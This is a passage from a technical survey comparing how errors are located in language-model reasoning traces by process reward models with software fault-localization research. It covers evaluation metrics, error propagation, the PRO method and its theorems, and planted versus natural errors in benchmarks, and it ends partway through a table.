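Top-5, the most popular measure in debugging research, is almost useless on GSM8K. According to Zheng and colleagues, 38% of its flawed solutions have fewer than five steps, so even the worst possible ranking would put the error in the top five. The Dafny programs, which average 88 lines, are an intermediate case. SNAP got a top-5 score of 32% on them, while the random baseline got 35%. Without the baseline, SNAP's score might have looked like a modest success.

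Reciprocal rank also has a high chance level. For five steps in random order, it averages (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ÷ 5 = 0.46, so the pens trace's score of 0.25 is well below chance.

The case against EXAM is weaker for reasoning traces, because 80% of a five-step trace is only four steps rather than a thousand lines of code. But the usual formula gives a perfect ranking a score of 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 on a five-step trace and 0.1 on a ten-step trace, so a PRM can appear to improve just because the solutions are longer. The Dafny version is the better choice for traces because, at any length, it gives a perfect ranking 0 and a random ranking 0.5 on average.

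Like a single prediction, a ranking needs a rule for ordering the steps. Ordering the pens trace by lowest score gives the true error rank 4. Ordering it by the size of the drop gives the step order 3, 1, 4, 2, 0, in which the error has rank 2. Ordering it by the probability that each step is the *first* error gives the error rank 1, if each score is treated as the probability that the step is correct given correct earlier steps. The same five scores therefore yield a reciprocal rank of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so a paper that reports a rank should explain which order it used.

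### The order of the steps

Ranking measures assume that a person jumps from one suspect to the next. That is reasonable in a large program, but a person who wants to know whether step 3 contains the first error also has to check steps 0 to 2. For a short trace, it may be easier to ignore the PRM and read from the top. In the pens trace, reading from the top reaches the error at the second step checked, while PRM A's ranking reaches it at the fourth. Errors in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps, so reading order is a strong baseline. Its mean first rank is the average position of the error plus one, because step numbering starts at 0.

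Because the steps are in order, some wrong predictions are also closer to the true step than others. The signed distance is the predicted step minus the true step. For the pens trace, choosing the first step that scores below 0.5 gives 3 − 1 = +2, and choosing the lowest-scoring step gives +3. Rank and distance measure different things. PRMs A and B both predict step 3, so both have a distance of +2, but step 1 ranks high as a suspect for one and low for the other.

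When a program restarts a failed solution from the predicted step, late predictions do much more harm than early ones. The average signed distance hides this difference, since a prediction two steps early and one two steps late average to zero. The shares of early, exact and late predictions, along with the typical size of a miss, are more informative.

Those shares also need a baseline. The error in the pens trace is near the start, so a random guess is early one time in five, exact one time in five and late three times in five. A PRM whose misses are mostly late may therefore be no better than random guessing. Distances also depend on how the trace is divided into steps.

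### Solutions without an error

Rank, EXAM and distance are defined only for solutions that contain an error. In ProcessBench, 1,179 of the 3,400 solutions contain none, so a study that used only these measures would have to drop more than a third of the benchmark.

Dropping them would hide a serious fault, because a PRM can have excellent ranks and still raise an alarm on every correct solution. Suppose a developer halves all the scores of PRM A. The pens trace now gets 0.475, 0.35, 0.31, 0.155 and 0.06, in the same order as before, so none of the five measures changes. But a sound solution whose steps each scored 0.9 now gets 0.45 on every step, and a threshold of 0.5 flags it at step 0.

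### What PRM studies report, and what they could add

Like most recent PRM papers, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports exact-match accuracies and F1, even though its method shortlists five steps in each solution before choosing one. The share of shortlists that contain the true error would be a natural top-5 score and would help show whether the method fails at shortlisting or at the final choice. This score would be less informative on GSM8K, where five steps make up nearly the whole solution.

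*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to the debugging measures. It trains a model that gives a reward to each token (a word or piece of a word) and places the error in a corrupted GSM8K solution at the largest drop in reward. It reports the results as Hit@k, which resembles the debugging name for top-N. *StepFinder* (2026) studies a related problem, failures by teams of AI agents, and uses a mean reciprocal rank that counts any rank below third as zero, so the pens trace would score 0. No PRM study appears to report all three of top-2 compared with chance, signed distance and false alarms.

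Accuracy over all steps is a poor guide to how often a model finds the first error. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, reports that its strongest model judged 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time. The two measures correlate strongly across models (0.90), so step accuracy is still a fair guide to which models are better at finding the first error.

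For flawed solutions, a paper could cover most of what exact match leaves out by reporting top-1 and top-2 scores next to those of a random order and of a guess that always names the most common positions. With traces this short, going beyond top-2 would make little sense. A top-2 score of 45% would be twice chance on OlympiadBench but only seven points above chance on GSM8K. Seven points is about two standard errors with GSM8K's 207 flawed solutions, so even that lead would be uncertain.

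For flawed solutions, the same paper could report the shares of predictions that are early, exact and late, and separately count the solutions in which the PRM flagged nothing. For sound solutions, it would need to report only the false-alarm rate, at a threshold chosen on other data. The paper would have to report top-1 and top-2 separately from these figures, because they come from a ranking that always puts some step first, whereas the other figures depend on the threshold.

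These measures are easy to compute from a PRM's step scores. A critic that names a single step gives no second choice, so a fair top-2 comparison would require asking it for two steps, most suspicious first.

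## How errors spread to later steps

Three of the five decision rules in the pens example place the error too late, at step 3 or step 4. The multiplication error occurs at step 1, but its consequences are easier to notice than the error itself. Programmers face the same difficulty, because a program often visibly fails far from the faulty line.

### From fault to failure

A faulty line causes a visible failure only if the program executes it, the execution makes some stored value wrong, and the wrong value affects the output. Researchers call these three conditions execution, infection and propagation. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) adds that a test must also check the part of the output that is wrong.

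Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, give the example of a function that should add 2 to a number and then, if the result is positive, return the remainder after division by 4. The faulty version multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2.

| Input | Correct function | Faulty function | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6, then 2 | 12, then 0 | Fails |
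| 5 | 7, then 3 | 15, then 3 | Passes |
| 1 | 3, then 3 | 3, then 3 | Passes |

A test that executes the fault but still passes is called coincidentally correct. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a strong form, in which a stored value is wrong but the output is correct (input 5), from a weak form, in which no value is wrong (input 1).

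Coincidentally correct tests mislead spectrum-based tools, which count every passing test as evidence that the lines it executed are sound. In Jones and Harrold's middle-of-three program, the test with inputs 3, 3 and 5 executes the faulty line but still passes, because the fault only swaps the first number for the second, which are equal here. Abou Assi and colleagues calculate that without this test the line's Tarantula score would be 1.0 instead of 0.83. *Kernel-based Detection of Coincidentally Correct Test Cases to Improve Fault Localization Effectiveness* (2018) gives an example in which three of the six passing tests are coincidentally correct, which leaves a sound condition ranked above the faulty one.

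The two Java studies suggest that wrong values rarely disappear within a single method but disappear more often when they have further to travel. Both studies used Defects4J, a collection of 395 real bugs. Jahangirova and colleagues ran single methods many times and found that wrong values practically never disappeared before the method returned. When they ran a whole program and checked only its final output, the rate of failed propagation rose from 0% to 11.4%. Abou Assi's team used the projects' own tests, many of which run large parts of a program, and counted 38 strongly coincidentally correct tests for every failing one. In two further programs the team examined, every wrong value that vanished did so after leaving the faulty function.

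Some operations also discard information, such as taking the remainder in the table or rounding in the pens problem. Suppose step 1 had been "5 × 12 = 61". Then 61 − 15 is 46, and 46 ÷ 3 is about 15.33, so each friend gets 15 because pens can't be split. The final answer is still correct, so checking it would not reveal the error.

### Tracing a failure back

Program slicing works backwards from a wrong value in the output. It collects the statements that computed the value, then the statements that supplied their inputs or decided whether they ran, and so on. The programmer can ignore the rest of the program, as long as the fault is not a missing statement.

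Slicing helps most when much of the program has nothing to do with the wrong value. In the pens trace, each step from 1 to 4 uses the result of the step before it, so the slice is the whole trace. A slice also doesn't rank its steps by how likely they are to be wrong, and many of the dependences in it may be harmless. Abou Assi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that most dependences between executed statements carry no measurable information.

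### Valid steps on a false premise

In steps 2 and 3 of the pens trace, the arithmetic is correct but uses a wrong number. ProcessBench labels only the first error, so it doesn't need a rule for whether such steps count as errors. Anyone who trains or tests a PRM on every step has to choose one, and the conventions differ.

*AgentProcessBench*, the benchmark for tool-using agents, counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves to an unrelated subtask. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) distinguish native errors, which are mistakes made in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps with a wrong premise. The table applies these rules to the pens trace, with an added step 5 in which the model corrects itself.

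| Step | Judged on its own | AgentProcessBench rule | Mukherjee's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 5 × 12 = 50 | Wrong | Wrong | Native error |
| 2: 50 − 15 = 35 | Correct | Wrong | Accumulation error |
| 3: 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 | Correct | Wrong | Accumulation error |
| 4: each friend gets 11 | Correct | Wrong | Accumulation error |
| 5: 5 × 12 is really 60, so each friend gets 15 | Correct | Correct | Correct |

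The first error is step 1 in every column, and only the labels of steps 2 to 4 depend on the convention. Under the AgentProcessBench rule, it isn't enough for a PRM to judge each step on its own. To give "50 − 15 = 35" a low score for the right reason, the PRM has to detect that the 50 is wrong, even if it failed to do so one step earlier.

### Why a PRM may react late

The exposure point of an error is the earliest step where a checker can notice that something is wrong, so it depends on the checker. Someone who redoes the multiplication notices at step 1. Someone who reads "5 × 12 = 50" without recalculating may notice nothing until step 3, when a fraction of a pen appears.

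A PRM that scores each step using only the steps so far can't revise its score for step 1 once the fraction appears. If it misses the mistake, its first clearly low score comes at step 3 or later, and a threshold rule then marks the step where the mistake becomes visible as the error.

A critic that reads the whole trace can use later steps to decide which earlier steps to recheck and to work out what an ambiguous step meant. This helps an imperfect checker, but a perfect one would not need the later steps, because the first error is by definition wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Later steps could also mislead a critic if a fluent continuation makes a bad step look sound.

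### How PRO searches for the origin

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, from September 2026, presents Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), a method based on the difference between where an error originates and where it becomes visible. PRO requires no training. It prompts a general language model to run a series of checks on a solution divided into blocks of one or more steps.

For each block i, the incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier blocks support block i, and the outgoing check tests whether block i is a valid basis for the next block. I(i) and O(i) are the results of these checks, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The last block has no successor, so it passes the outgoing check automatically.

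PRO flags a block that fails the incoming check and accepts one that passes both checks. If a block passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one (a mismatch), PRO splits it and the next block into smaller pieces and checks them again. It then clears the block if the inconsistency arose only because the blocks were too coarse, and flags it otherwise.

The first flagged block is where the error becomes visible, which may not be where it began, so PRO then looks for the source in a stage called attribution. The language model reads the full solution and lists up to five candidate blocks, and PRO makes sure the flagged block is among them. The model repairs each candidate by rewriting it, then repeats the incoming and outgoing checks on the repaired version. Finally, it picks one candidate based on the flagged position, the order of the candidates and the results of the repairs.

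The pens trace shows how much depends on this last stage. If each step is a block and the incoming check misses the multiplication error, the outgoing check on step 1 also passes, because "50 − 15" follows from "5 × 12 = 50". Later steps that carry the wrong number forward are consistent with the steps next to them, so the first alarm probably still comes at step 3.

The repair test has a related problem. If PRO correctly changes 50 to 60 at step 1, the next step still subtracts 15 from 50. If the test is applied literally, the outgoing check on step 1 now fails, which counts against step 1 even though the error started there. A programmer avoids this problem by rerunning the program after repairing a line, which updates the later values.

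### What the theorems prove

The case for the outgoing check rests partly on two theorems, which compare two positions:

τ_seq = the smallest i with I(i) = 0

τ_exp = the smallest i with I(i) = 0 or O(i) = 0

If no such block exists, the position is infinite. By the first theorem, τ_exp is never later than τ_seq and is sometimes earlier. It is never later because every block that counts for τ_seq also counts for τ_exp, and adding blocks to a set can't make its earliest block later. The theorem would also hold for a method that flagged extra blocks at random, so an earlier flag is an improvement only if it is closer to the actual error.

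It may not be, because a failed outgoing check shows a conflict between two blocks without showing which is at fault. Here are two altered versions of the pens trace:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | First error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 50 | 60 − 15 = 45 | Step 1 |
| 5 × 12 = 60 | 50 − 15 = 35 | Step 2 |

The outgoing check on step 1 should fail in both versions. In the second version, the incoming check alone would correctly accept step 1 and reject step 2, which introduces an unexplained 50. But τ_exp is step 1, which is one step too early. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity and includes the refinement and attribution stages to address it.

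The second theorem is that no rule based only on the incoming verdicts can always recover τ_exp. The proof uses two solutions in which every incoming check passes, so their incoming verdicts are identical. τ_exp is 1 in one solution, because the first block fails its outgoing check, and infinite in the other, because nothing fails.

This is also correct, but it follows almost directly from defining τ_exp in terms of outgoing verdicts. It doesn't prove that a checker needs later steps to find the first *error*. If the incoming check never made a mistake, the first block to fail it would be the first error, and τ_seq would be enough to find it. The paper notes that the theorems don't identify the source, so we need the experiments to tell whether PRO finds it.

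### PRO's results

The most informative comparison is with Graph of Verification (GoV), which checks each block only against what came before it. Both methods used the same four language models on ProcessBench's 400 GSM8K solutions.

| Model | Errors located: GoV | Errors located: PRO | Sound solutions accepted: GoV | Sound solutions accepted: PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
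| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 76.8% | 97.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% |

PRO's F1 is on average 0.6 points higher, which is too little to establish an advantage on a set of this size. Its largest gain in locating errors is with Qwen2.5-72B, where it locates 12 more errors but also rejects 13 more sound solutions. GSM8K solutions are also short, so an error has few later steps to spread to. The paper's appendix lists MATH and OlympiadBench as part of the evaluation, but the results cover only GSM8K.

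On 450 medical solutions, half of them with a planted error, PRO had a higher F1 than GoV with every model. It located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors, depending on the model, but accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the sound solutions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a single reading of the full solution located slightly more errors than PRO (44.9% against 42.2%) but accepted only a third of the sound solutions.

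One of the medical solutions, about a boy with type 1 diabetes, illustrates the intended benefit. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim, steps 3 and 4 make reasonable statements about the immune system, and step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells". (Beta cells produce insulin, and furosemide is a drug that increases urination.) GoV flagged step 5, while PRO flagged step 2, which matches the label. From the paper's description, though, the mistake at step 5 looks independent of the one at step 2.

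The best evidence that PRO helps with errors that spread comes from an artificial task, summing numbers in a triangle, in which the researchers could vary the depth of the reasoning. With Llama-3.3-70B, PRO scored 1 point below GoV at depth 2, but 3.5 points above it at depth 4, 7.5 at depth 6 and 9.9 at depth 8. We would expect this pattern if PRO were tracing errors back over longer distances. But deeper problems also have more steps to check, and the study didn't directly measure how far each error's origin was from the step where it became visible.

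The researchers also removed parts of PRO, using Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K:

| Version | Errors located | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No outgoing check, refinement or final choice among suspects | 56.3% | 68.6 |
| All but the outgoing check | 58.9% | 69.3 |
| All but refinement | 50.7% | 64.5 |
| All but the final choice among suspects | 44.9% | 57.8 |
| Full PRO | 68.1% | 79.1 |

Adding the outgoing check and refinement made the bare version worse until PRO could also choose among suspect steps. This fits the weakness in the theorems, since an outgoing check raises alarms earlier but doesn't necessarily locate the error more accurately. The full version's 12-point lead over the bare one is less impressive because GoV reached the same 68.1% with the same model.

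### First errors in agents' work

The best of the 20 models tested on AgentProcessBench, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended reasoning, was much better at judging steps (81.6%) than at finding the first error (65.8%). The benchmark contains 1,000 runs by AI agents, with human labels for 8,509 steps. A step is +1 if it is correct and useful, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. (In the measure for first errors, a run without errors counts as a success if the model marks no step −1.)

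*AgentProcessBench* hypothesises that an early mistake causes later ones, which are easier to recognise than the root cause. This may be true, but per-step accuracy and first-error accuracy would differ even if later mistakes were no easier to recognise. Suppose an agent errs at step 3 of a ten-step run, and the labelling rule counts every later step as wrong because it depends on that error. A model that marks only steps 5 to 10 as wrong labels eight of the ten steps correctly but misses the first error.

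In the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the model, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22. Spreading errors are again one possible explanation. Another is that a long run gives the model more chances to flag a correct step before the real error, and a single false alarm makes its first-error prediction wrong.

The instructions for the models also affect which step counts as the first error. The model must judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible search that later proves useless isn't an error. A false statement can also count as neutral if no later step relies on it, whereas ProcessBench would count it as an error.

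The researchers tested whether the rule of marking dependent steps as wrong helps to choose the best of eight runs. Without the rule, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% when DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning judged the steps, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini. With the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. These percentages are all multiples of 1/53, which suggests that the test had 53 tasks and that the differences were seven, three and two tasks. Only the seven-task difference is large enough to take seriously.

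### Does a view of the whole trace help?

Zhang and colleagues tested how much GPRM gains from having the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones as extra inputs. They removed these inputs from a 4-billion-parameter version and ran it on ProcessBench and on PRMBench, a benchmark that also tests detection of errors throughout a solution.

| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
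| Full | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Without verdicts on earlier steps | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Without later steps | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Without either | 57.0 | 66.2 |

Removing the later steps lowered the score by 16 points on ProcessBench but only 1.3 on PRMBench. So seeing the later steps seems to matter much more for finding the first error than for judging steps in general. This is probably because one false alarm early in a solution makes the first-error prediction wrong, but is only one wrong verdict among many on PRMBench.

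Zhang's team attribute most of the improvement to detours, which look like mistakes until a later step uses them. If they are right, the later steps mostly prevented alarms that came too early. This differs somewhat from the benefit the pens trace would suggest, which is tracing late alarms back to their source.

The 16 points may also overstate the value of later steps. GenPRM-7B, which isn't given them, scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, the same as the 4-billion-parameter GPRM after its second stage of training. GenPRM-7B is larger, but its result shows that a PRM can do well with only the prefix. GPRM also learned to judge steps with the rest of the solution available. If the researchers withheld the later steps only at test time, as their mention of an "identical" model in a related comparison suggests, part of the drop comes from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

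In that related comparison, the reported gain from later steps is a rise in the average of the two benchmarks from 61.6 to 72.6, with 9.6% more text. But 61.6 is the average in the table above for the version without either input. The version that lacks only the later steps averages 64.0, so those steps add about 9 points rather than 11.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Recent language models often notice their own mistakes and go back, as in step 5 of the extended pens trace. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond the First Error* that PRMs trained only on steps up to the first error are poorly prepared for this behavior. They tested three PRMs on solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and others with a mistake that the language model later corrected.

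| PRM | Accepted: no errors | Accepted: corrected error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |

Yang's team count each rejection as a mistake because the solution ends correctly. That is reasonable if the PRM is used to pick good answers. If it is used to find the first error, rejecting a solution in the last column may be correct, since the solution does contain an error. The 27% for Math-Shepherd doesn't show which step caused the rejections, so it isn't enough to judge how well that PRM locates errors.

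For their own training data, they had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, label each step by two rules. A step that builds on an error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is correct. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. The resulting PRM had an F1 of 0.83 at judging steps, and the best of five others had 0.77. But the test labels follow the same rules as this PRM's training labels, so a PRM that accepts "50 − 15 = 35" because the subtraction is valid loses marks for following a different convention.

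The study also measured how much the labels after the first error help. A PRM trained on the same solutions cut off at the first error reached 78.0% on 500 MATH problems when picking the best of 64 answers, compared with 79.2% for one trained on the full labels. Adding truncated solutions until the number of labelled steps was equal raised this to 79.2% too. So the later labels seem to help mainly by adding more labelled steps. On a set of 30 harder competition problems, the PRM trained on the full labels still led by two problems.

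Self-correction also makes the purpose of a predicted error location less clear. A teacher may still want to point to step 1, but a program that restarts failed solutions has no reason to, because the mistake was later corrected. It is also unclear whether a detour counts as an error. When Xie and colleagues used a language model to correct training labels, they instructed it to mark a step incorrect if later reasoning had to fix a "misleading direction" that began there. GPRM would treat some of the same steps as useful exploration, so the two methods could identify different first errors in the same text.

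### First in the text or first in the logic

A step in a reasoning trace rarely depends on every step before it. Mukherjee and colleagues use a language model to identify each step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. These links form a graph much like the one used in program slicing. The model then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only its premises. If a step is valid but has a wrong premise, a rule marks it as an accumulation error.

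Models were good at finding the premises. Llama-3.1-70B found 97.6% of those in GSM8K solutions, measured against reference labels from an OpenAI model. The table shows how often two models correctly labeled steps in solutions with wrong answers when given all the earlier steps and when given only the premises.

| Type of step | Llama-3.1-70B: all steps | Llama-3.1-70B: premises | GPT-4o: all steps | GPT-4o: premises |
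|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Accumulation error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The improvement on accumulation errors is large, but part of it comes from the labelling rule. With the graph, the model only has to find the native error, and the rule then labels the steps that depend on it, whereas a model shown all the steps has to recognise how the error spreads. The gain on native errors matters more for locating first errors, and with Llama-3.1-70B that gain came with many more false alarms on correct steps.

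This premise-based method did less well in a direct test on first errors. The PRO study used it as a baseline on GSM8K, where it located fewer errors than GoV with all four models and also accepted fewer sound solutions. Mukherjee's team might have got better results with their own setup, but the comparison does not support the idea that a premise graph is enough to find the first error.

The graph does show a problem with labeling a single first error. Suppose the shop problem also mentions 4 boxes of 10 pencils and asks for the total number of items. A solution has "5 × 12 = 50" at step 1, "4 × 10 = 30" at step 2 and "50 + 30 = 80" at step 3. Steps 1 and 2 are independent native errors. Step 1 comes first only because the model happened to count the pens before the pencils, but a PRM that catches only step 2 gets no credit on ProcessBench. With premise links in the labels, a benchmark could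 accept either step 1 or step 2 as an origin, but not step 3.

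## Planted errors and controlled edits

Even careful annotators disagree about where a natural error begins. A researcher who inserts an error into a correct solution knows exactly where it is. For this reason, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used 42 traces with one planted, hand-checked error in each. Planting an error also produces two traces that differ only in the edit, so any difference between their scores must come from it.

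The best tools for finding planted errors may not be the best for finding natural ones. This has happened in debugging research.

### Artificial and real faults in software

For a long time, researchers mostly tested fault localization on faults they made themselves. They inserted some by hand and generated others with a tool that makes small changes to code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. They call a program altered this way a mutant.

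In 2017, Pearson, Campos and colleagues, in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, tested ten published claims that one technique beats another. They used 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from the same Java projects, and matched them closely. Each artificial fault altered a statement that a programmer had changed to fix one of the real faults, and the project's own tests had to detect it. (The team's longer technical report, *Evaluating & improving fault localization techniques* (2016), gives the counts as 3,242 and 323 and reaches the same conclusions.)

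Five of the seven techniques, including Tarantula and Ochiai, were spectrum-based. The other two, Metallaxis and MUSE, were mutation-based. They make small changes to each statement of the faulty program and check which tests then behave differently. The table gives mean EXAM scores, where lower is better.

| Technique | Family | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | Mutation | 0.0432 | 0.0753 |
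| Op2 | Spectrum | 0.0503 | 0.0476 |
| DStar | Spectrum | 0.0510 | 0.0404 |
| Ochiai | Spectrum | 0.0514 | 0.0405 |
| Barinel | Spectrum | 0.0562 | 0.0416 |
| Tarantula | Spectrum | 0.0569 | 0.0429 |
| MUSE | Mutation | 0.0781 | 0.2061 |

Seven of the ten claims held on artificial faults, though most of the differences were tiny. None held on real faults. Four were reversed: Ochiai beat Op2 and Metallaxis, and both Op2 and Tarantula beat MUSE. There was no significant difference for the other six, including the familiar claim that Ochiai beats Tarantula.

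The change from artificial to real faults doesn't explain all four reversals, because MUSE also lost to Op2 and Tarantula on the team's artificial faults. It lost by very little there and by a lot on the real ones.

Mutation-based tools have an unfair advantage on mutants. If the fault is a − b in place of a + b, the tool will eventually try a + b, all the failing tests will pass, and the statement will get a very high score. Almost no real fault disappears after one such change. About 10% of the real faults also involved a statement that the tools couldn't mutate, for instance because the program would no longer compile. These statements went to the bottom of the list, which greatly worsened the mean scores. When Pearson and colleagues instead ranked the seven techniques on each real fault and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first.

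The smaller number of real faults doesn't explain the lack of significant differences on them. The team averaged the results for the artificial faults belonging to each real fault, which left 310 data points, and the differences on artificial faults were still significant. Restricting the comparison to real faults on a single line, which most resemble mutants, didn't make the two rankings agree. In the Python study by Rezaalipour and Furia, spectrum-based techniques did best and mutation-based ones came second.

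Metallaxis did so well on mutants because it searches for faults by making the same kind of edit that created them. A PRM trained on errors written by a language model could have a similar advantage on a benchmark whose errors also come from a language model.

### PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, a benchmark of 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, almost entirely from planted errors. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to introduce a particular kind of flaw, such as redundant steps, circular reasoning, false statements, contradictions between steps or missing conditions. One of the nine categories contains only correct solutions and tests whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer.

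Five volunteers checked 10% of the benchmark and judged over 92% of the modifications correct. If the rest is similar, up to about 500 problems have an incorrect modification. Many PRMs were also trained on PRM800K, so their training data may include the original solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such models out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason.

The main measure, PRMScore, averages two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and one for identifying correct steps. For wrong steps, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are wrong and the share of wrong steps that the model flags. Random guessing scores 50.

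Among the models of early 2025, a Gemini 2.0 reasoning model and o1-mini scored highest, at 68.8 each, although o1-mini was tested on only a subset of 394 problems. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 68.2, Math-Shepherd 47.0 and human participants 83.8. Newer critics have been tested on *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that uses the same measure, where GPT-5.4 scored highest at 75.4. Its problems are different, so the gap between the two top scores doesn't measure progress.

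Many PRMs labeled nearly every step correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM labeled 95% of PRMBench's correct steps as correct, but also 69% of its wrong ones. A new training method, which rewards a model for scoring a correct step above a wrong one in the same place, reduced the share of wrong steps labeled correct to 47%.

PRMBench is less useful for testing localization than its size suggests. PRMScore covers all steps and gives no extra weight to the first error. About a quarter of the problems have a redundant or circular step, which doesn't necessarily count as an error under ProcessBench's definition. The larger Qwen PRM scored 50.4 on redundancy, no better than random guessing, but 78.6 on false statements made with confidence, a category more relevant to finding the first error.

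The traces also differ from ordinary failed solutions. They average 13.4 steps, with the first flawed step around the eighth, but only 2.1 steps are labelled wrong, so most of the steps after the planted error must count as correct. In the pens trace, by contrast, the wrong product affects every later step.

Some PRMs rank very differently on planted and natural errors:

| PRM | PRMBench (planted) | ProcessBench (natural) |
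|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 50.5 | 74.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 31.5 |

The Qwen and Skywork models are almost tied on PRMBench but more than 30 points apart on ProcessBench. GenPRM is as good as the Qwen model on ProcessBench but close to chance on PRMBench. This resembles the result for the debugging techniques, but the comparison is much weaker than Pearson's because the two benchmarks use different measures, several teams produced the results, and scores depend on the threshold (another table in *PRMBENCH* gives the same Skywork model 36.2).

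A matched test would be easy to build from flawed ProcessBench solutions by keeping the correct steps before the first error and replacing the natural wrong step with a planted one. A PRM that scores each step using only the steps up to that point doesn't need the rest of the solution. If it scores planted errors much lower than natural ones after the same correct steps, results on planted errors will overstate its ability to find natural ones.

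### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A language model makes mistakes where it assigns a high probability to a wrong step. A program that plants errors can put them at any step, so a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself, even if it is of a common type.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained small language models on multiplication and Sudoku solutions in which a planted error was followed by an admission of the mistake and a correction. The models admitted planted errors much more often than errors that came from a twin model trained only on clean solutions. For one model on Sudoku, the rate was 94% for planted errors and 8% for the twin's errors. For another on multiplication, it fell from 83% to 20%. The smallest drop was from 100% to 78%.

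Unrealistic errors can't be the whole explanation, because for multiplication the planting program could reproduce more than 95% of the natural errors exactly. Wu and colleagues think the difference comes from the context, since natural errors occur where a model is prone to them. But the models were judging the work of a near copy of themselves. A PRM may share fewer blind spots with the model it checks, though it may share many if both come from the same model family.

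A method's advantage on planted errors can also carry over to natural ones, though this has to be checked. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) developed a search for false steps on planted errors, then applied it to solutions that a language model had written unaided. The search kept a strong lead over a baseline that learned from examples in its prompt.

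Planting an error can also change the style of a solution. If GPT-4o rewrites one step of another model's solution, a PRM might detect that change instead of the mistake. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* mentions this risk and avoids it in training by presenting a later step from the same solution too early. In the pens problem, this could mean putting "45 ÷ 3 = 15" right after step 0. The wording is natural, but the step is true, so this teaches a PRM more about the order of steps than about mistakes.

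Song and colleagues found that Math-Shepherd and another PRM were better at detecting planted errors that came later, while the best critics did about equally well at every position. Natural errors in ProcessBench tend to come early, so a benchmark with late planted errors could overstate how well such PRMs find natural ones.

Planted errors can also carry through to the later steps. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a correct chain of formal logic, insert a wrong step and use a theorem prover to check that it doesn't follow from the earlier steps. Their program then recomputes every later step from the wrong conclusion, and a final stage turns the chain into ordinary language. The error's location is certain, and the later steps are consistent with the error, as in a natural failure.

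On 100 of these traces, Gemini-3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first error in 82.5% of cases. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Training on 20,000 such traces raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's ProcessBench score from 4.1 to 19.2, only slightly above the score of about 15 expected from random guessing. The model was trained on logic traces but tested on mathematics, so planting the errors may not explain the weak result.

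### Repair, rewording and relocation

A correct location is not enough to show that the PRM responded to the error. It could have picked the right step because errors are common there, or because of how the step is phrased. Three edits can help rule this out:

- **Repair.** Correct only the flawed step. The drop in its score should vanish.
- **Rewording.** Change the wording but not the content. The predicted location should stay the same.
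- **Relocation.** Plant the same error in a different step. The predicted location should move with it.

Here is what they do to the pens trace.

| Step | Original | Repaired | Reworded | Relocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens | 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens | 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens | 5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens |
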